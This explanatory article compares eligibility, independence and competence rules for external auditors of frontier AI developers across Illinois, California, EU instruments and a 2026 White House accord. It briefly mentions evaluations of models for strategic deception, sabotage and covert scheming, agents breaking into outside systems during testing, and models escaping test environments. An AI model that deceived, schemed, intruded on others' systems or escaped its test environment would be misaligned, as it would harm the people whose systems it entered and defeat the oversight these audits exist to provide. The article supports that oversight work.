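# Eligibility criteria for external auditors of frontier AI developers

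## External audits of frontier AI developers and the question of who may perform them

In an external audit of a frontier AI developer, a person or body outside the company examines its models, controls or legal compliance and reports a conclusion. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For most of the field's history, these companies decided for themselves whether to let outsiders in, whom to invite and what to show them. By the autumn of 2026, several governments and most of the large American developers had endorsed some form of outside audit but had settled much less about who should perform it.

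*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of the practice. Auditors use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verifying means confirming a specific claim, such as a figure for the computing power used in a training run. Evaluating means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. "Assessment" covers either activity or both. An audit is an assessment in which a "qualified party" systematically examines evidence to give others assurance. Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024 and then founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI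 safety audits*.

Two parts of this definition limit who can be an auditor. First, the work depends on secrets, so an auditor has to be someone a company can trust with them. This excludes a researcher who probes a public chatbot from outside, however skilled. Second, the work covers the whole company: misuse of models, unintended behaviour, information security, social effects such as addiction to AI, and how managers make safety decisions. Few organisations have all of that expertise, and Brundage and colleagues suggest assembling it through subcontracting and consortia. They also want a "qualified party" to be deeply expert and free of commercial and political influence. That is a reasonable aim, but nobody could use it as it stands to decide whether a given firm may do the job.

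### Four kinds of work that go by the name of audit

A **compliance audit** checks whether the developer did what a law or its own safety framework requires. Suppose the framework requires a named executive to approve a risk assessment before every release. The auditor collects the assessments, compares the approval dates with the release dates, picks a sample of releases and interviews the people involved. Someone with a background in financial or quality auditing could do most of this without having trained a neural network, though they would need help judging whether the risk assessments were sound.

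A **model evaluation** is a test of what a model can or tends to do, or of how well its safeguards hold. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 evaluation in which the organisation tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and "in-context scheming" (covertly pursuing a goal of its own), and compared it with other recent OpenAI models. Such evaluations are experimental research, and who should carry them out depends on the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, would match a cybersecurity specialist to cyber risks and a biologist to biological ones.

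The Forum's account of outside assessment expressly excludes auditing and compliance. It describes outsiders who confirm a developer's own tests, outsiders who apply different methods, and outsiders who add expertise or capacity to the developer's team. The last role is closer to consultancy. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, a research laboratory that OpenAI presented in November 2026 as one of its independent assessors, will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work may well be valuable, but a firm that had helped to debug a training run would be reviewing its own work if it later audited the resulting model.

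In a **security review**, the reviewer checks whether someone could steal the model, whether an insider could tamper with it, and whether the model could escape its test environment. Penetration testers, who break into a client's systems with its consent, have the relevant skills but may know little about how models behave. A reviewer's findings would help attackers, so the reviewer's own security matters more than in most compliance work.

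**Treaty inspection** has so far only been proposed. An inspector would check whether a developer in one country was complying with an international agreement, and would have to convince governments that suspect the developer, and perhaps its home government, of deliberate deception. The inspector's nationality could be decisive, though it would hardly matter in an ordinary compliance audit.

Actual engagements combine testing models with assessing the companies that develop them. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) received participating companies' most capable internal models and non-public information on how the companies used and monitored AI internally. METR ran experiments on the models and also assessed the companies. An eligibility rule written for one of these jobs can therefore exclude the people who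 are best at the other. Requiring an accountancy qualification would probably exclude METR's researchers, while requiring a record of machine-learning research would probably exclude the people best placed to review company files.

### Who does the work now

Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. The best-known are the small nonprofits METR, Transluce, and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and the American and British government institutes as outside testers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors to work inside the company.

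Commercial firms have entered the field with far more money. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, to evaluate its models from inside. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Auditors could also come from the older testing industry. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the German TÜV inspection bodies as its model. These bodies grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865.

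Government institutes also test models. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found problems before release that developers then fixed. Singapore, Canada and France also have institutes. Institutes' access to models can depend on politics. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on passing American models to the British institute, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*.

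Participants in the debate cite accounting firms mainly as a precedent, and often as a warning. Neither Anthropic's first embedded partner nor any of OpenAI's four is an accounting firm, although accountants' habits of sampling and documentation suit a compliance audit well. Academics contribute methods and criticism. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence objected to letting companies write their own tests and then "grade themselves".

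### What an eligibility criterion is, and what it is not

An eligibility criterion is a condition that a person or body must meet before it may perform an audit. Some criteria are precise and take little judgement to apply, such as a rule that nobody who worked for the developer in the past 12 months may audit it. Others, such as a requirement for sufficient technical expertise, are open-ended and must be interpreted case by case.

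Rules on access, method and publication do different work, though they often sit in the same contract. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contain all four:

- **Eligibility.** OpenAI reviews and approves each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing.
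- **Access.** The team gets six weeks with a handful of models, including their raw written reasoning. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides.
- **Method.** Transluce may use some of its own tools and tests.
- **Publication.** Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI keeps internal.

Official guidance divides along similar lines. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* covers publication and recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge their work and, where feasible, repeat it. An outline for an AI testing standard by NIST, the American standards agency, covers method. Neither document specifies who may do the testing.

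Poor access hampers even a good auditor. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio agreed to evaluate it over five business days but received only four, NPR reported. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Testing SecureBio's competence or independence would not have revealed this problem. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of assessors but objected that they had less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

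A developer's power to veto individual auditors is in effect an eligibility criterion that the audited company itself applies. This veto was among the main complaints in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep security risks out of its offices, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether it rejected someone as a security risk or as an awkward critic.

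### Four ways of applying a criterion

Someone has to decide whether a particular auditor meets the criterion. There are four main arrangements.

- **Developer's choice under a statutory test.** Legislators write down what an auditor must be, and the developer picks one that it believes fits. Nobody checks beforehand, though a regulator or court may do so later.
- **Registration.** Auditors enter a public list after supplying required information, with little or no prior test of quality. The public learns who is in the business and what they have declared about themselves. California's governor signed a law creating a registry of evaluators in September 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).
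- **Designation.** A public authority decides that a particular auditor meets its criteria. Fathom's proposal for government-licensed "independent verification organizations" is of this type. As Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, describes the plan, an organisation could lose its licence if it failed to ensure the safety outcomes that the government had set.
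- **Accreditation.** A recognised accreditation body formally finds that an auditor is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certifications with endorsements for specialties, so that a laboratory might qualify for biological risks and not for information security. They would add a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, with power to revoke accreditation.

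The arrangements are easy to combine. For example, an authority could designate only accredited firms, or require registered auditors to pass a test later. The same eligibility rule can be enforced very differently under each arrangement. Under the first, the developer itself judges whether an auditor complies with a ban on significant commercial ties, at least until someone sues. On a register, the auditor may only have to declare that it complies. A designating authority or an accreditation body would have to check the accounts.

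### Why it matters when the audited company chooses and pays

Suppose a developer needs an annual audit of its safety controls and two firms bid. The first wants ten weeks, interviews with staff it chooses and the right to publish. The second offers three weeks and already earns substantial income from installing the developer's models for other clients. Both firms may be honest, but they know that the developer is paying, wants to release its next model soon and will choose an auditor again next year. Without an eligibility criterion, the developer can accept the three-week bid and truthfully announce that an external auditor has approved its controls. A rule against auditors with other significant business from the developer would exclude that bid, but it would not secure the ten weeks or the right to publish.

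Scholl points to credit ratings before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies that rated their packages of loans, and if an analyst at one agency hesitated to give the top grade, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified those agencies, so a place on an approved list does not by itself remove the incentive to please the client. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that she hears a milder version of this from AI evaluators: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

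Anthropic chose Accenture as an evaluator and funds the work directly, though Anthropic holds that the money should in the long term come from pooled or government sources, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's tools to companies, according to NPR. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter arguing that embedded evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. Whether Accenture meets that criterion depends on what counts as significant, and perhaps on whether Faculty counts as separate from the rest of Accenture, but the letter's signatories have no power to decide either point.

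### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

External evaluation drew relatively little attention until the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during testing. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no detailed standards for the testing and does not identify the auditors. Nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, and legislators in Illinois, California and the European Union had by then adopted relevant rules. Demand for auditors had grown within weeks, but the field consisted of a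 few dozen organisations and had no shared criteria for who qualifies as an auditor.

Drafters of such a test must decide how strict to make it. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers in their careers, so a rule excluding everyone with a past connection could leave very few who understand the technology. A loose rule would let in the three-week bidder. Drafters must also decide who should apply the test: the developer, a public authority, an accreditation body or, in part, the auditors themselves. The two decisions depend on each other, because a word like "significant" protects the public only to the extent that the person interpreting it is willing to reject auditors.

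## The eligibility rules adopted so far

Six instruments address how strict the test for auditors should be and who should apply it: one law in Illinois, two in California, a code of practice and a regulation in the European Union, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House. Only the Illinois law requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and it lets them choose one without anyone's approval. In California, a public agency will vet auditors, but developers don't have to use the ones that pass. The European Commission vets and appoints experts, but only for evaluations it decides to carry out. Nobody yet requires regular audits by auditors whom a public body has approved beforehand.

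### Illinois: a yearly audit by a firm the developer picks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) requires audits of any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Section 10 requires such a company to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. Under section 10(d), the company must retain a third party each year to audit its compliance with section 10, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

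Much of this is ordinary compliance work. The auditor checks whether the framework covers the ten topics in the statute, whether the company followed the framework, and whether a transparency report accompanied each new model. But section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks this thoroughly has to judge whether the company's public claims about its models are accurate, which is hard to do from the files alone.

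The conditions on the auditor are brief. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results.

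A general audit firm could meet the competence test by pointing to a past contract with two AI safety researchers, since section 10(d) does not specify how many such people a firm needs or how much of the audit they should do. On independence, the Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". An auditor that owns shares in the developer plainly has one. It is debatable whether a firm has one if it earns $50 million a year installing the developer's models for other clients, and the developer's lawyers would presumably reply that this is not an interest in the developer itself. Section 10(d) also has no rule on former employees or on firms auditing their own earlier work.

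The Act relies on disclosure for these matters. The audit report must name the people who worked on the audit, describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest, and declare any conflicts those people have. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the state's Attorney General. Section 10(d) gives neither of them a role in appointing the auditor, so officials will probably not examine the auditor's credentials until the audit is over.

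The Act sets no security standard for auditors either. It guarantees them all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying or require auditors to read documents on its premises. A firm with poor security could therefore qualify, as long as the developer did not let it keep copies of the documents.

### California's compulsory register

California completed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. Under the final text of the first, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The term means an audit that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law.

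That definition covers compliance audits, but probably not the work of a laboratory that only measures what a model can do, because such work does not examine the company's controls. "State law" most naturally means California law, so the definition probably also excludes audits under the Illinois Act. AB 1405 does not itself require any company to commission an audit.

To register, an auditor pays an annual fee and supplies its name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any certifications or accreditations, and a description of its services in at most 500 words. The accreditations would include any under ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems. The auditor must also supply its standard operating procedure, with the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. The agency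 publishes all of this with a notice that registration is not a state endorsement. The statute does not describe an examination or any grounds for refusing an applicant, although the agency may adopt regulations.

The stricter part of the law governs registered auditors once they take on a covered audit:

- An auditor must decline if it has an interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. A reasonable audit fee does not count by itself.
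- It may not evaluate its own work, including any system, process or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- It may not assign anyone whom the client employed in the past 12 months in a post with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit.
- Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit (an earlier draft extended this to 12 months afterwards).
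- The team must collectively have the necessary skills, including any specialised expertise that the subject requires.
- The auditor must follow any further professional standards that the agency adopts.

The 12-month bar is the most precise of these rules, but applying it still requires judgment. A former sales manager could join the audit team the week after leaving the developer, but someone who had run its safety testing could not. A researcher who had occasionally advised on that testing would be a borderline case.

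Enforcement starts with complaints of misconduct, which anyone can submit through the agency's website. Auditors may not punish employees who submit them. The agency may then investigate. If it finds a violation, it may remove the auditor from the register, after notice and a chance to correct the problem, or refer the matter to the Attorney General. The agency may never learn about an auditor that quietly ignores the rules and has a satisfied client.

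Licensed accountants must also register, but the law treats them as meeting every condition in the list above if they comply with the California Accountancy Act and with the ethics code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. They can satisfy AB 1405's rules on the content of audit reports in a similar way. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back.

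The exemption makes sense for independence, because accountants already answer to a licensing board and a second, overlapping set of rules would mostly add paperwork. But it also covers competence. An accounting firm with no machine-learning specialists would have to meet only its own profession's standard of competence, and accountants have so far played little part in examining frontier models. Read literally, the exemption even covers standards that the agency has yet to adopt, because the duty to follow them is among the requirements accountants are deemed to satisfy. The agency could argue that its standards are among the "applicable professional standards" on which the exemption depends, but the text in CalMatters does not settle the point.

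### California's voluntary designation

The second law offers auditors a stronger credential. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. These are auditors that the agency has determined have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. An applicant must show its qualifications, explain which benchmarks and methods it would use (the legislature did not specify any), and supply documents the agency can use to verify the application.

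In setting and applying its criteria, the agency must consider at least the applicant's approach to assessing risks, whether its personnel have "sufficient technical expertise", how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the company it assesses. The agency has to turn these phrases into criteria an applicant can use. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so employees of the companies under assessment will help shape the criteria for their assessors.

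SB 813 requires an IVO to have "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, but it does not prohibit financial dependence. Its conflict-of-interest rules require the IVO to ensure that financial relationships do not affect its judgement, and allow it to take payment at reasonable market rates if the payment does not depend on the results. Some reports say that the bill bars financially dependent auditors, which is an easy mistake to make because the EU Code of Practice has an almost identical requirement that adds the word "financial". An organisation that earned most of its income from one developer could still apply in California, but it would have to persuade the agency that its safeguards worked.

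Older accounts of SB 813 are also unreliable about which body would handle standards. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version that would have created a dedicated standards commission, but the legislature later gave that work to an existing agency.

The final text leaves security out of the four minimum considerations, but the agency must consider "lapses in cybersecurity" when it sets procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The agency could add a security test at the start, and it would be strange not to, since it would otherwise have to wait for a lapse before it could act.

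Developers do not have to hire an IVO, but doing so may help them in court. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive. GovBuddy shows no comparable advantage for auditors beyond the IVO title, so it is hard to predict how many will apply.

### The EU Code of Practice: open criteria and a way out

The European Union's rules for evaluators hired by developers are in a voluntary code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission in July 2025, gives companies a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, but the experts who chaired the code's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

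A company that signs the Code must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its models, in addition to running its own tests. Because this work is model evaluation, the qualifications are scientific. Evaluators need significant expertise in the relevant risk and experience testing models. They also need appropriate information-security protocols and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they will see.

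For evaluation teams in general, the Code gives three indications of expertise:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having designed an evaluation method that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

Since these are only indications, a self-taught security researcher with the right record could qualify, and a doctorate would not guarantee a place.

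Under the European Commission's definition of independence, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company or its subsidiaries and associates, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. The Commission gave no figure for how much income from one developer amounts to dependence.

A signatory does not need outside evaluators in two situations. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model already assessed, which roughly means that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and the company sees no materially different way for it to cause harm. A flagship model will seldom meet this condition, because companies usually release flagships for their greater capability, but a smaller and cheaper version often might.

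In the other situation, the company has looked for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one. It must have started the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It may then proceed without an evaluator if it accounts for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Some such exemption is hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Without it, a shortage of biologists who know how to test models could delay a release or push companies to hire whoever was available. But the exemption also means that a developer can benefit from applying the criteria strictly. Suppose a company advertises for auditors at a low fee, gets three applicants, and finds two financially dependent on it and the third too inexperienced. Each finding could be correct, but nobody outside the company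 would test the model.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can object. Before placing a model on the market, the company must send the office a report that uses the qualification criteria to explain its choice of evaluator, or justifies not having one. The office therefore sees the decision after the company has made it, and possibly only shortly before release.

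Different eligibility rules apply to other outside reviewers. Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, and each company publishes its own criteria for selecting them. The Code also provides for independent security reviews where a company's in-house expertise is inadequate, but the European Commission listed no qualifications for the reviewers beyond independence.

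The AI Office evidently considers the criteria unfinished. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), dated 12 June, it sought experts for an online workshop, tentatively set for 15 July, on the independence and qualifications of evaluators whom companies engage under the Code. Applicants needed experience of high-quality model evaluations or a strong record of writing about their governance. That would have brought in many of the people whom any new requirements would bind, who know the work best but also have an interest in how strict the requirements are. There is no readily available public record of what the workshop concluded or whether it went ahead on that date, so signatories still have only the Code's wording to go by.

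### Experts whom the European Commission appoints

The workshop did not cover evaluators acting for the European Commission. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, the Commission may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or if it lacks the information to judge whether a company complies with the Act. It may do this itself or appoint independent experts to do it on its behalf.

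The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how. Article 3 lists what the Commission must take into account when it assesses an expert's independence:

- any ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources that the expert shares with a provider
- any earlier appointment as an evaluator for the Commission
- any contracts with the company concerned, or with another provider, over at least the previous 12 months

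The Commission weighs these factors, so a contract that ended six months ago counts against an expert but does not automatically exclude them. Before the appointment, the Commission must also assess whether the expert has or can use suitable information-security protocols.

Each expert must declare any interest that others might reasonably see as compromising them, including the circumstances of close family members. Article 3 bases the content of the declaration on the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up a scientific panel to advise on the AI Act.

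Article 3 contains little about technical competence. The AI Act also applies the scientific panel's criteria to these experts, including up-to-date scientific, technical or sociotechnical expertise and an ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Any more specific requirements will have to come from the Commission's selection documents. Under Article 4, the Commission can issue an open call and use the responses to keep a standing list, from which it can pick experts without further procedure. It can also run a public procurement procedure or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

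Direct appointment is quick, but it draws on a panel of at most 60 members, with no more than three from any one participating country. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU states or of the European Free Trade Association countries in the European Economic Area. American and British organisations now do much of the testing of frontier models, so the Commission may need the open call to reach them.

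A company that objects to the chosen expert can send the European Commission reasoned observations that the expert does not meet the legal criteria. The Commission may end the appointment if these observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this, if changed circumstances cast serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to keep information secure. By contrast, OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce lets the company approve each member of the team.

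The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, thought the draft of these rules was too weak. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) compared the draft with practice at other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare their interests from the past five years. The draft looked back 12 months and concentrated on formal ties such as contracts, so it missed research funding, access to computing power and seats on advisory boards. It also did not require experts to declare their interests.

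Uuk accepted that the field was too small to adopt pharmaceutical-style rules immediately, and proposed phasing them in. Until 2 August 2028, experts could come directly from a developer, regardless of past ties, but current ties would disqualify them. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude an expert. For the two years before those 12 months, the Commission would consider only ties to the company under evaluation. In both phases, experts would have to wait 12 months after an appointment before forming new ties with a provider.

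The Commission adopted part of Uuk's proposal. The final text requires declarations of interest. Uuk had also asked for these to be published, which Article 3 does not require. The text allows the Commission to dismiss a compromised expert, whereas Uuk's proposal would have required it to do so. It has no waiting period after an appointment and no phase-in. Until August 2028, the adopted rule is stricter on past ties than Uuk's proposal, because a recent contract already counts as a factor. After that it is looser, because such a contract will never exclude anyone automatically. If the pool of evaluators grows by 2028, as Uuk expected, the case for such a flexible rule will be weaker.

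### The White House Accord

Under the accord of 29 September 2026, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection at each signatory (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The published wording does not define independence, set competence or security conditions, or give a date by which the work must begin. "Auditor or evaluator" is broad enough to cover an accounting firm, a consultancy or a small research nonprofit.

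Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor. Each company is to have an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. This could make the auditor more independent of the managers whose work it examines, but the accord does not clearly let the committee choose the auditor.

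The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may write the eligibility criteria for their own auditors. The accord's steps could later become law. In the meantime, developers cannot use the accord to comply in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly allows companies to comply through an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document only if it requires independent audits, and the accord is voluntary.

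### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Main conditions on the auditor | Who chooses the auditor | Who checks eligibility | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Public Act 104-0538, section 10(d) | Demonstrated competence; no financial interest in either direction; payment not tied to results | Developer | Nobody in advance; state officials receive the redacted report | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer qualifies if later |
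| California AB 1405 | Registration; no impairing interest; no self-review; 12-month bar on staff from relevant posts; competent team. Separate route for accountants | Whoever commissions the audit | State agency, mainly after complaints; Board of Accountancy for accountants | Register and ban on unregistered audits by 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Sufficient expertise; no operational or management dependence; financial relationships must not affect judgement | Developer, if it wants an IVO | State agency, before designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028; no date for the first designation |
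| EU Code of Practice | Expertise in the risk and in testing models; security protocols; no financial, operational or management dependence | Developer that has signed the Code | Developer first; AI Office through the developer's report | Since July 2025 |
| Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, Articles 3 and 4 | Independence, weighed on listed factors; declaration of interest; security protocols; expertise as set in the call | European Commission | European Commission, before and during the appointment | 10 August 2026 |
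| White House Accord | "Independent" and "external", both undefined | Company, in the absence of any other rule | Nobody outside the company | Signed 29 September 2026; no start date for audits |

A hypothetical case shows how much these rules differ. A nonprofit evaluator earns 60 per cent of its income from examining one developer at market rates, and owns no shares in it. Its lead researcher left the developer eight months ago, after working on the safeguards that the nonprofit would now examine.

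In Illinois, the nonprofit could probably take the job if it disclosed the researcher's conflict. Under AB 1405, it would have to leave her off the team, and its dependence on one client would matter only if that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A Californian official considering the nonprofit for designation would ask whether its safeguards kept the income from affecting its judgement. Under the EU Code, it would very likely be too dependent on its client to count as independent. The European Commission could weigh the contracts against the nonprofit's expertise and appoint it anyway. A signatory of the White House Accord could simply describe it as independent.

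### Gaps in the calendar

Illinois developers must start retaining auditors on 1 January 2028, the day California's designation criteria are due. SB 813 sets no date for the first designation, so a developer choosing its first Illinois auditor will have no list of designated organisations to consult unless the Californian agency finishes well before its deadline. Even once California has designated organisations, designation will have no formal standing in Illinois, although a developer could cite it as evidence of "demonstrated competence".

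The register may open a year after that. AB 1405's rules on conflicts and competence apply only to registered auditors, so during 2028 someone could audit a company's compliance with California law without being subject to any of them. The agency may open the register before the deadline of 1 January 2029. If it doesn't, auditors will first be able to register on the day it becomes illegal to work without registration.

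AB 1405 also may not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" an audit that another statute or regulation requires, if that requirement took effect before AB 1405's own dates. An auditor doing such work could argue that it need not register. The drafters may only have meant to stop the new register from holding up audits already under way, but the wording in CalMatters is broader.

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their first embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026, before any of the American eligibility rules applied. Those evaluators will be obvious candidates for the first compulsory audits, but their current work could disqualify them from some audits in California, though not in Illinois. AB 1405's bar on self-review has no time limit, so a firm that materially helped to build a developer's monitoring system in 2026 could not audit that system under California law in 2029. Section 10(d) of the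 Illinois Act would not stop the same firm from auditing it in 2028, if the firm had no financial interest in the developer.

In Europe, signatories of the Code have had to look for qualified evaluators since 2025, but the AI Office was still gathering opinions in the summer of 2026 on what the qualifications should be. The Commission's power to evaluate models began on 2 August 2026, eight days before its rules on experts came into force. It can already appoint members of the scientific panel directly, but it must select anyone else through an open call or a procurement procedure.

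## Independence from the developer

The hypothetical nonprofit fared differently under each rule because the rules test different kinds of independence. One covers share ownership, another past employment, and another control of the report. Each guards against a different reason for going easy on the developer, and any one of the seven reasons can be enough to sway an auditor.

### The parts of independence

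The criteria in this table are examples, though several resemble wording that legislators or companies have already used.

| Part | Bias it guards against | Precise criterion | Open criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and financial interest | The auditor gains when the developer's value rises | No shares, options or loans, except through a diversified fund | No financial interest in the developer |
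| Dependence on fees | Fear of losing the main client | At most 15 per cent of annual income from one developer | No financial dependence |
| Payment tied to results | A direct reward for a favourable conclusion | A fixed fee, agreed beforehand and due whatever the auditor finds | No payment that encourages a particular conclusion |
| Other services | Reluctance to upset a client that buys more than audits | No other sales to the developer for 12 months before and after the audit | No other significant commercial business |
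| Movement of staff | Loyalty to old colleagues, or hope of a job | A 12-month bar in both directions | No employment tie likely to impair objectivity |
| Self-review | Reluctance to find fault with one's own work | No audit of a system for which the auditor wrote code or tests | No audit of anything the auditor materially designed |
| Control over conclusions | The developer softens or hides findings | The developer may redact only listed categories of information | Conclusions free from the developer's control |

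A flat ban on owning shares in developers would disqualify anyone with an ordinary pension, because almost every index fund holds Google, Meta and Nvidia. Shares in private developers are a harder problem, because a former employee with a large holding may be unable to sell it and may still have it long after a 12-month cooling-off period ends. An ownership rule therefore needs to cover the individuals on the audit team as well as the firm, and to specify whether they must sell their shares or stay off that developer's audits.

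A cap on fees is hard to meet because there are so few developers. The 15 per cent in the table comes from accountancy. If a listed company provides more than that share of an audit firm's fees two years in a row, the profession's international ethics code requires extra safeguards. An accounting firm has thousands of potential clients, but only six companies signed the White House Accord. An evaluator that worked for all six and earned the same from each would get nearly 17 per cent of its income from each one. It could meet the cap only by finding other income, such as donations or government contracts.

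Accenture would easily meet the cap. Its annual revenue is around $70 billion, so even if it received as fees the whole $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years, that would be about 0.3 per cent of its revenue each year. If the cap were applied to Faculty alone, the same fees could be most of its income. The cap therefore favours large general firms unless its drafters apply it to the unit that does the work, and these firms are also the most likely to be selling the developer other services. A fee cap therefore needs an accompanying rule on other services, like the one for audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.

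California's SB 813 and the Illinois legislation both forbid payment that depends on results. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. A three-year appointment that the developer cannot cancel would reduce that incentive more than any rule on fees, although it would also keep a bad auditor in place for the full term.

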